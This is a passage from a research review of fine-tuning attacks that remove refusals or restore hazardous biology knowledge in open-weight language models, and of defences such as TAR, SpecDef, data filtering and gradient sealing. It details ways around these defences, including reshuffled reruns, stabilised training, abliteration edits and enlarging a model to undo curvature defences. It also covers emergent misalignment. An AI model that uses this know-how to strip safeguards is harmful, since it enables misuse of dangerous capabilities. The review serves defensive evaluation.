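The curvature account concerns data whose gradient is initially unrelated to refusal. Other harmless data weakens refusal from the first training step. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless instructions so that a safety-tuned model tended to refuse them, then trained it on the original harmless answers. As the model learned to answer these instructions instead of refusing them, it also became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

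In one experiment, researchers made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers. Before training, they measured refusal loss on the instructions, which is the average loss per token on a fixed refusal sentence. A low value means the model is inclined to refuse. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version and had a language model rate the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

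| Refusal loss before training | Instructions refused before training (%) | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6 | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18 | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49 | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88 | 2.03 |

The more strongly the model had tended to refuse, the more harmful it became. The original wording gave a score of 1.00. Each result comes from one training run, so the order of the middle two could be luck, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is large.

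The loss of refusal also depended on whether a superficial pattern set the altered instructions apart. When one did, the model could learn to ignore the pattern and keep refusing elsewhere. The model initially refused 94 percent of one dataset and 91 percent of another, but training on the first led to 5 percent attack success and training on the second led to 69 percent. The main difference was that only the first offered this shortcut. The damage therefore depends both on how strongly the data pushes against refusal and on whether the easiest way to fit the data is a narrow rule or a general change.

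Training on 1,000 ordinary instructions did almost no harm in these experiments. Three models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on the same requests afterward. This is hard to reconcile with the 85.7 percent attack success that Guo and colleagues report after 100 harmless examples, but the experiments differed. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which Guo and colleagues found to be protective at first. Wang and colleagues also started from released chat models, whereas Guo and colleagues aligned their own models, presumably with less safety training.

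Wang and colleagues also compared the directions of the weight changes. In one type of attention matrix, the update from ordinary instructions had cosines of 0.11 and 0.29 with the updates from two harmful datasets, far higher than unrelated directions would have. The overlap may come from something harmless, such as learning to give direct answers in a certain format. Still, it suggests that the starting assumption of near-orthogonality needs to be checked for each dataset.

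The internal activity of a model offers another way to see the same drift. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, identified a few directions in each layer's activations that produce refusal, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated those directions less and less as training went on, and the directions themselves shifted. Their defence leaves the weights frozen and learns small edits δ to the activations, with the loss

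L_task + c‖Pδ‖²

where P keeps the part of the edit that lies in the refusal directions and c sets the strength of the penalty. Attack success on a standard list was 0.85 percent, compared with 70.5 percent after LoRA. Mathematics accuracy was lower, at 67.0 compared with 76.0 percent. However, 21 percent of the defended model's replies on the same list received a top or near-top harmfulness rating, so the attack success rate probably misses many harmful replies. Whoever does the fine-tuning also has to choose to include the penalty.

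### Narrow and general solutions

Two of Springer and colleagues' datasets, the bad medical advice and the risky financial advice, come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful data about one topic starts behaving badly on unrelated topics. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion weights, and finds that the smallest possible LoRA update, a single rank-one matrix, can cause it.

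The training data doesn't require misbehaviour to spread to other topics. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compare two solutions to the same task: a general one, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, and a narrow one, in which it gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. According to a post by the same researchers, they obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on other topics. Models can learn the narrow solution, but the general one is more stable and more efficient. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules tested on one model improved broad behaviour while keeping the training loss as low.

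This seems odd at first, because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions could in principle fit the medical data just as well. A reader of the post suggested that the narrow solution needs an internal test for whether a question is medical. Whenever the test misses a medical question, the model gives a normal answer and incurs a large loss. The general solution avoids these errors because it needs no such test. If that is right, ordinary training leads to the general solution because it is simpler, much as Wang and colleagues' models changed their refusals generally when no shortcut was available.

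Another reader asked whether the two solutions are joined by a path of low loss or separated by a barrier. Unlike the question about safety-tuned and harmfully fine-tuned models, this is the standard question about loss barriers, because both solutions should have low loss on the same examples. If there is a barrier, a model that has reached the narrow solution might stay there under further training on the same data, but if there is a downhill path, the model could move to general misbehaviour once the penalty was removed.

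### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility of refusal to how much data each training stage uses. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training text. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so further fine-tuning first erodes the behaviour learned from the smaller dataset. They call this tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity". In their experiments, performance on the safety-trained behaviour fell quickly at first and then much more slowly, and the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

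That curve has almost the opposite shape to a fourth-power law, which starts slowly and then accelerates. Both could be right if the slow start ends within a few steps, but no one appears to have fitted both to the same training run.

The comparison with a spring can be misleading because fine-tuning minimises only the loss on its own examples. That loss has no term for the pretraining text, so nothing actively pulls the weights back. Any pull must come from what pretraining left in the weights, such as a compliant reply that is still nearly as likely as the refusal. Behaviour can also revert without the weights returning to where they were. In the harmful fine-tunes that *AsFT* measured, the weights moved somewhere new.

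Bach and colleagues' paper on continual safety alignment draws two further claims from this work. Training a model out of its aligned behaviour reaches a lower loss than training it in, and more deeply aligned models revert faster. The first claim suggests that descent is easier away from alignment than towards it, although some of the difference could arise because one set of replies is more predictable. If the second claim is right, more safety training would make refusal easier to remove. In Perin and colleagues' main results with LoX, however, exaggerating the safety-training change made refusal harder to remove. More training on aligned examples may affect the distance to the edge differently from a longer move in the same direction.

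## Training-resistant weights: TAR and spectral deformation

The evidence so far does not show a large loss barrier arising on its own between a safety-tuned model and its harmfully fine-tuned copy. Some researchers have therefore tried to create an obstacle by changing the weights before release so that later training on harmful data fails. One method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), trains the model against simulated attacks. Another, SpecDef (spectral deformation), rewrites a few weight matrices so that the model's answers stay the same but ordinary training breaks the model.

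### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR in 2024, mainly to protect unlearning. Its developers took Llama 3 8B and first scrambled the model's internal response to text on a hazardous subject, such as biosecurity. That step alone lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions to 27.3 percent, but it gave little protection against fine-tuning attacks, which brought accuracy back up to an average of 61.6 percent.

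They then trained the model in two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how well the attack worked and changes θ so that the next one will work less well. Over 750 rounds, this pushes down

λ_TR E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is a loss that is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain keeps the model's general abilities in place. The two λ values set the balance. Working out exactly how a change in θ would alter the end of a 64-step run would cost too much, so TAR computes the slope at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

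The choice of L_TR determines the shape of the obstacle. When TAR's developers maximised the attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, forming a ridge that an attacker could cross by continuing to train. They did better by maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which means training it to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. This makes the obstacle a plateau, in line with their aim to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value".

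The plateau appeared in tests far longer than the simulated attacks. In one test, the loss on hazardous text stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, whereas a model unlearned by another method recovered in under 20 steps. Giving equal probability to each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would produce a loss of about 11.8. The table shows accuracy (%) on multiple-choice questions about three hazardous subjects, averaged over 24 to 26 attacks, and accuracy on general subjects before any attack, where random guessing would score 25 on either set.

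| Subject | Hazardous, no safeguard | Hazardous, RMU after attacks | Hazardous, TAR after attacks | General, no safeguard | General, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. It protected refusal much less. After harmful fine-tuning, attack success was 63.9 percent with TAR and 72.5 percent for the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. For refusal, the developers used an outer loss that rewards the attacked model for still preferring refusals, and they note that this doesn't necessarily flatten the attacker's loss.

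A TAR model could still learn a harmless subject. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised economics accuracy from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while biosecurity accuracy only rose from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. This run was gentler than the 1,000-step attack, though, with a tenth of the learning rate. The developers also found that where TAR resisted an attack, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too, so the attacker was left with a model that was broken in general and not just on the hazardous subject.

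### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on a TAR model five times each, shuffling the training data differently each time. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45 percent accuracy on biosecurity questions. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, so a single run could have produced them, but an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result.

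TAR's developers later traced part of the problem to a bug in their data loader, which made their tests repeat data orders already used in the simulated attacks. They confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the data order and reported that the plateau holds consistently for 500 steps. The paper's claim of resistance has dropped from up to 5,000 steps in the first version to hundreds in the current one.

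Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks failed. In the first few steps of these attacks, the gradients were very large and the loss spiked. They suspect that these gradients moved the weights so far that the model broke. When they stabilised the start of training, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy every time.

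That smooth run is the most useful result for the question of barriers, because the loss on hazardous text falls all the way from TAR's weights to a model with the knowledge restored. TAR's plateau may therefore be where the model ends up after a bad first step breaks it, rather than a feature of the loss surface around the released weights.

The knowledge was also still in the model. Fine-tuning on text that left out the hazardous material largely restored it. With an early TAR model, putting the same questions in Llama's chat format raised accuracy from about 25 to over 45 percent without any training. The developers found that hazardous text had contaminated the data meant to preserve general ability, and a version trained on cleaned data no longer had this weakness. But TAR had damaged this version's capability and weakened its refusals before any attack. It often answered harmless questions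 such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama, and its compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

Averaging over attacks can also hide a weakness, because an attacker would choose the attack that works. Both teams found that LoRA largely defeated TAR, but LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in the original average.

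RepNoise, a related defence described in *Representation Noising* (2024), was just as sensitive to chance. It pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards random noise. The paper's appendix reports that the defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another, at the same learning rate. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack five times with shuffled data. At two of the learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after an attack.

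### A trap, a longer road or a sharper slope

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from theory and ask what could slow an attacker's training at all. Let M be the largest curvature of the attacker's loss and d the distance from the released weights to a solution. A standard result guarantees that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is shorter than ε within

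(Md/ε)²

steps. A large value only weakens the guarantee and doesn't prove that training will be slow, but M and d are two quantities that a defender could try to raise. A third option is to leave the model in a bad local minimum, where descent stops before it reaches a useful solution.

Such a trap would be the closest thing to a true loss barrier, because the safety-tuned model would sit at a local minimum of the compliance loss, with higher loss in every direction. Rosati and colleagues reject the idea because theory suggests that high-loss minima are rare in deep networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and training with added noise can escape from it. The first reason is the weakest, since it concerns minima that occur naturally and a defender would be building one deliberately. But the loss would have to rise in each of billions of directions, whereas the barriers that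 Lubana and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately built lay on a single line.

Rosati and colleagues also reject distance as a way to make weights resist training. They argue that pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, so fine-tuning doesn't have to move them far. Methods that tried to increase the distance by gradient ascent have not been effective. The harmful fine-tune of Qwen2.5 fits this argument, since it moved the weights only 0.071 units. Siddiqui and colleagues found that distance helped in small image classifiers, but the link between distance and resistance was weak across 30 unlearned language models.

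That leaves curvature, which a defender can raise by a factor of a million without changing what the model does.

### Why curvature limits the step

Take a loss with one sharp direction a and one gentle direction b:

½(Ma² + mb²)

where M is much larger than m. A gradient step of size η turns a into (1 − ηM)a and b into (1 − ηm)b. If η is greater than 2/M, then a grows in size and changes sign at every step, and training diverges. With the safe choice η = 1/M, a reaches zero at once, but b shrinks only by the fraction m/M per step and needs about M/m steps to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. If M rises ten-thousandfold and m stays the same, whatever the model has to learn along b takes ten thousand times as long.

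Training stops working when its steps are too small, because computers store weights with limited precision and an update much smaller than the weight it changes can be lost to rounding. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at rates below about 0.000001. If the defender can push the largest stable learning rate below the smallest effective one, no learning rate will work.

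SpecDef is the exception that the earlier argument about descent allowed for. It leaves a path of decreasing loss, but makes the loss curve too sharply for training to follow that path with steps of a practical size.

### The same outputs from sharper weights

A network's curvature depends partly on how much its weight matrices stretch the vectors that pass through them. The largest stretch is the matrix's largest singular value, σ₁. Rosati and colleagues show that some blocks of the Hessian have the form of a product ABC, where B is one of the weight matrices, and that

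σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) σ₁(B) σ(C) cos θ₁ cos θ₂

Here σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the outer matrices, and the angles measure how well the directions each matrix stretches line up with those of the next. If they line up badly, a cosine can be close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. SpecDef therefore usually changes several singular values in several layers (25 in each of five layers in most of the experiments).

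For one weight matrix W, SpecDef multiplies the chosen singular values by a large number α. It then inserts an extra layer C that divides them by α again. If W′ is the enlarged matrix,

CW′x = Wx

for every input x, so the model computes the same function as before. On standard tests, Llama's scores moved by at most about one point even when α was a billion.

An example with a single weight shows why the deformed model trains differently even though its outputs are the same. Suppose the original weight is 1 and the deformed model replaces it with c × w′, where w′ = α and c = 1/α. With the loss ½(cw′ − t)², for some target t, the curvature with respect to c is w′², or α². When α is 10,000, the curvature is 100 million, compared with 1 in the original. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam's first step changes the original weight, and so the output, by about 0.00001. The same step in c changes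 the output by 0.1 when α is 10,000, and by 10 when α is a million.

SpecDef therefore creates no loss barrier. The product of C and W′ can still take every value that W could, so any path from a safety-tuned model A to a harmful model B has a counterpart in the deformed model with the same losses along it. Refusal, compliance and capability loss at the starting point are also unchanged. SpecDef changes only the distances between weight settings, which affects training because the training program works with the weights as they are stored.

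The deformed model should also have a much narrower safety basin than the original, because α magnifies any random noise in C. Chen and colleagues instead proposed widening the basin as a defence. Rosati and colleagues found that quantization immediately made deformed models unstable, which is a drawback because many people quantize open-weight models to run them on smaller machines.

### Relearning speeds

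To compare defences, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned 8B Llama 3 models on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and tested them on 255 others. The table shows how many steps the models took to exceed 60 percent accuracy at each of four learning rates, averaged over three runs. Runs stopped after 510 steps. ELM is another unlearning method, and NPO-SAM is NPO combined with an optimizer that favours flat regions.

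| Model | Starting accuracy (%) | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0 | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4 | diverged | diverged | diverged | diverged |

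TAR appeared to work at the lowest learning rate, where accuracy was still 30.7 percent after 510 steps, but at the highest rate it failed after 66 steps, or about 400 questions. The other defences applied to a finished model failed after 20 to 63 steps, and a model pretrained on filtered data failed after 126. TAR's three runs varied so much that its lead over NPO-SAM at the highest rate means little. Some of the accuracy gained during fine-tuning may also come from practice at this kind of exam, because even the undefended model improved from 48 to over 60 percent within ten steps.

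SpecDef's entries instead record divergence, defined as a doubling of perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a rise of ln 2, or about 0.69, in capability loss per token. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because, they argue, an attacker wants a working model. That is reasonable, but they stopped each run at that point, so the table doesn't show whether more training would have repaired the damage. Because runs were limited to 510 steps, it is also unclear how a much longer run at a lower learning rate would end.

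The same kind of test on refusal used harmful questions with compliant answers. Undefended Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to more than 60 percent of test questions after 293 steps at the lowest learning rate and 40 steps at the highest. With α at a million, every run diverged within ten steps and the share of harmful answers stayed below 5 percent. With α at 10,000, which had been enough to stop relearning, some runs did not diverge. At the lowest learning rate, at least one of the three runs must have reached the harmful target without diverging, in no more than about 20 steps. A SpecDef model with too small a multiplier can thus be easier to retrain than an undefended one. The one-weight example suggests that this happens because moderately magnified steps speed up learning and only very large ones prevent it. The scores are not fully reliable, because the classifier sometimes rated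 garbled text as harmful.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against three optimizers that estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it. All three diverged once α was large enough, although two were often more effective than Adam against the older defences.

This difference led them to ask whether TAR and the others also work by raising curvature. They found that the singular values of those models' weights were almost the same as in undefended Llama, and they propose that the defences create flat regions in the loss on particular data. In their tests, a modest increase in curvature removed most of the resistance. The singular values alone can't show whether the defences raise curvature, because the theorem guarantees a sharp loss when those values are large but doesn't guarantee a gentle one when they are ordinary. TAR's very large early gradients suggest that the loss around its weights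 isn't simply flat. On either account, TAR's resistance depends on how the attacker's optimizer takes its steps.

### The cost of an unselective defence

SpecDef cannot distinguish harmful training from any other kind. It would keep ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally removing refusal, but only by stopping the fine-tuning itself. Many users download the weights so that they can adapt the model to their own data.

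SpecDef needs no training and takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whereas TAR needed eight large processors and hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks. On GPT-OSS 20B, a SpecDef multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably stop harmful LoRA fine-tuning, but a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge.

### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues prove that this protection has a limit. Under fairly mild assumptions about the data and the network's components, raising curvature without bound while keeping the outputs fixed requires enlarging singular values in the weight matrices. An attacker who knows about any such defence can restore normal training by making the model larger. The compute this takes grows linearly with model size, and the required size grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier α.

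They tested this on a safety-tuned model with 360 million weights, which loses its refusals within ten steps when undefended. Applying SpecDef to every layer enlarged it to 876 million weights. Undoing the defence then required the model to grow by a further factor of about 4 at α = 100,000, 6 at α = 1 million and 10 at α = 10 million. The last figure may be too high, because the paper gives the final size as 4.99 billion weights, 5.7 times 876 million, and memory use also rose 5.7 times, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

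These costs would deter a casual user but are a minor inconvenience for anyone with a good graphics card and the relevant knowledge. A tenfold increase would be a more serious expense for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend curvature control only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and not for security, where someone is. SpecDef's changes to the model are not hidden, and Rosati and colleagues did not try to develop a stealthier version because the theorem would apply to that too.

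The theorem covers defences that slow training by raising curvature, but not models that lack the knowledge an attacker wants or whose abilities decay when someone trains them on harmful data.

### Obstacles that depend on the data

A more useful defence would block harmful training and allow the rest. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to do this using the condition number, the ratio M/m of the largest to the smallest curvature, which set the number of steps in the two-direction example. They analyse linear models, then add terms to pretraining that control the condition numbers, and report that the method also works on deep networks.

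Curvature can differ between tasks at the same weights. If a linear model turns each example into a list of features z and fits its last layer by squared error, the Hessian for that layer is the average of zzᵀ over the data. Harmful and harmless examples have different features and so different Hessians. A developer could in principle shape the features so that the ratio is large for one set of examples and small for the other. This is harder the more the two sets have in common, and requests for help with a crime are usually written in the same language as harmless requests and are often about the same subjects.

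Self-destructing models make successful harmful training useless to the attacker. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) traces the idea to Henderson and colleagues (2023), who looked for weights that remain easy to fine-tune on harmless tasks but are a local optimum for harmful ones. Rosati and colleagues consider trapping a model in such an optimum impractical. Later versions instead aim to make the model collapse during harmful training. CTRAP simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed token, while SDD makes high-quality answers less likely as harmful training proceeds. If this works, compliance loss may fall along the attacker's entire path while capability loss rises.

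Making a model harder to fine-tune protects only against attackers who need to fine-tune it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested hardened open-weight models with well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the test. An attacker may therefore be able to access a model's harmful knowledge without changing the released weights.

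## Tests of tamper resistance in open-weight models

Even an attacker who can draw out harmful knowledge without fine-tuning needs that knowledge to be in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep it out by filtering text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data. They then tested whether fine-tuning could teach it to the resulting models.

### Models that never learned the subject

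O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To filter the training data, they first searched every document for terms that another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove, using 0.83 percent as much computation as the training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers found no loss of general ability on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

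The attacks consisted of fine-tuning the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their pretraining data. Two attacks used LoRA and two changed all the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text.

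Missing knowledge is a different obstacle from a loss barrier around refusal. Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo refusal, even if none of them contains the information the attacker will later ask for, but knowledge the model lacks has to come from the fine-tuning data. Compliance loss may still fall throughout that training, so there need not be a barrier, but the attacker has to train for much longer. If a harmful question and its answer take up 300 tokens, 100 such pairs come to 30,000 tokens. The biology fine-tune used about 10,000 times as many.

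The computing cost is still small. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at three dollars per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck, because producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. However, once an attacker has paid for a dataset, they can share it or reuse it on later models.

The figure of 10,000 steps also depends on the kind of training data. The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' comparison resisted for only 126 steps, but they trained it on WMDP's biology questions instead of scientific text. Part of its gain may have come from test-taking shortcuts, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on these questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a subset that excluded questions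 other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, a defender can't assume that an attacker will choose the kind of data that takes more steps.

Filtering also fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's abstract, which contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same test. The researchers point out that a model adds less danger in such cases, because a person who can find the text can also read it.

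Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. The filtered models had no instruction training, so the experiment doesn't compare a safety-tuned model with a harmfully fine-tuned one. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found their models sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If they are right, developers can use filtering to limit what a model knows about weapons, but would still need another way to protect refusal.

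### TamperBench and the search for the worst case

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal survives tampering in 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had up to eight billion weights, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. Eight of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it answers.

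For each model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without this limit, the search lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model no longer refuses, but its answers may be of little use.

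Each model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across all the models, close to the 0.84 of the strongest attack, so an attacker would gain little from a more elaborate method. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the harm score to 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for the 8B version.

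For 14 of the 21 models, the strongest attack was a form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore produced a harmful version of each of these models that kept most of its ability. The benchmark doesn't measure loss between the original and harmful versions, so it can't show whether a loss barrier lies on the straight line between them.

The defences mostly failed. TAR's released model did best, with a worst score 0.12 below that of ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. But before any attack it scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. Another method, CRL, separates harmful from harmless requests in the model's internal activity. It made no real difference to malicious attacks, but it lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which could help users who want to keep the refusals.

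Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. With four of them, average harm after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others reduced Llama's exam score to 7–9 percent, about the same as guessing among ten answers, and attacks still restored much of the harm. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

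Some of these methods worked against the weaker attacks their developers had in mind. When the attacker could train for at most 64 steps on data that was 2 percent harmful, a tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences tested this way. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could enforce limits like these, but nobody can enforce them on a downloaded model.

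The rule on lost ability has a weakness when a defence has already damaged the model. The limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attack on TAR's model counts only if it lowers the score by no more than 1.8 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 exam questions, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points for a score near 18 percent, so chance could decide whether an attack counts. Comparing with the undefended model would be more realistic, because an attacker who can download that version has no reason to use a damaged one.

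### Edits that need no training

Kuo and colleagues found that defences against fine-tuning can also fail against simpler edits to the weights that need no training. This fits the geometry of the loss landscape, since an edit can jump from one set of weights to another without passing through those in between, so neither a ridge nor steep curvature blocks it.

Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) trains a model to resist abliteration, an edit that suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal. Each round of ART abliterates a copy of the model, measures how likely the copy has become to give harmful answers, and changes the original so that the next edit will be less effective. A second loss term preserves the model's usual good answers. ART simulates attacks during training, as TAR does, but each simulated attack takes a single step.

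The table shows attack success (%) for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SEAM is one of the self-destructing defences.

| Existing defence | Edit, without ART | Edit, with ART | Fine-tuning, without ART | Fine-tuning, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| SEAM | 98.0 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| TAR | 83.0 | 67.0 | 50.4 | 43.0 |

ART reduced the success of the edit by 16 to 34 points here, and by 16 to 44 points on a small Gemma model. ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best protection against both attacks, but the edit still succeeded two times in three. On the Gemma model, ART alone also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 0 to 11 percent. Training against one attack seems to protect mainly against that attack, so a developer would need to know in advance what an attacker will try.

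### Preventing a model from learning a chosen subject

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers the case that filtering does not address, in which an attacker tries to teach the model knowledge it lacks. The method is meant to weaken the gradient that the attacker's data would produce.

Inside each layer of models such as Llama and Qwen, thousands of gates control how much of a signal passes through. If u is a gate's input, the gradient for the weights that feed the gate contains the factor φ′(u), where

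φ(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The slope φ′ is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.03 at u = −5 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. A gate with a strongly negative input therefore passes almost no gradient to its weights. To choose which gates to close, Li and colleagues briefly trained a copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and looked for gates whose inputs had risen. They then trained the original model to push those inputs below a negative threshold, give unhelpful answers on the subject, and keep its other abilities.

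Like TAR, the method is in effect designed to create a plateau in the attacker's loss, where fine-tuning could stall without meeting a barrier.

They tested this by teaching models new facts about 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. In one version, the defender and the attacker had different facts about the same authors, and in the other they had the same facts. The table shows what percentage of the answers one could extract from each model after five passes through the attacker's data.

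| Model | No defence | Sealed, different facts | Sealed, same facts | NPO, same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 | 66.7 |

When the attacker trained on different facts from those used in the defence, the gains in protection were modest, and the largest model learned as much as it would have with no defence. This is the realistic case, because a developer can't know exactly which data an attacker will use. Protection was much better when the facts were the same. But NPO, an existing unlearning method, did about as well on three of these four models, so sealing the gates may have added little beyond suppressing the answers.

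Other measurements suggest why. At release, sealing had reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by only about 23 percent on the attacker's data. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5 2B, the researchers blocked all updates through the 10 percent of channels they expected to matter most, while keeping the total size of each step the same. The model still learned about three quarters as much as it did without the block. Training can use other directions when some are blocked, because so many are available. The Adam optimizer could also weaken the protection. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so it takes nearly the same step when the gradient is uniformly smaller but points the same way.

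The main result looks stronger for knowledge that a model already has, but the attack that Li and colleagues used, with 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.000004, was probably too mild to distinguish a strong defence from a weak one. After 125 steps, a sealed 7B model scored 34.1 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 65.4 percent for the undefended model. A model treated with RMU, the older unlearning method, scored 34.8 percent in the same test, although RMU had given little protection in the tests by TAR's developers.

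The sealed models could still learn a harmless subject. After two passes through economics text, their loss was within 0.005 of the undefended models' loss. That is an advantage over SpecDef, which stops all ordinary training.

### What a useful test would vary and report

Several defences, including TAR and SpecDef, looked strong until someone changed the attack. A test should therefore cover a range of learning rates, several optimizers and random seeds, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It should also include at least one attack designed against the defence being tested.

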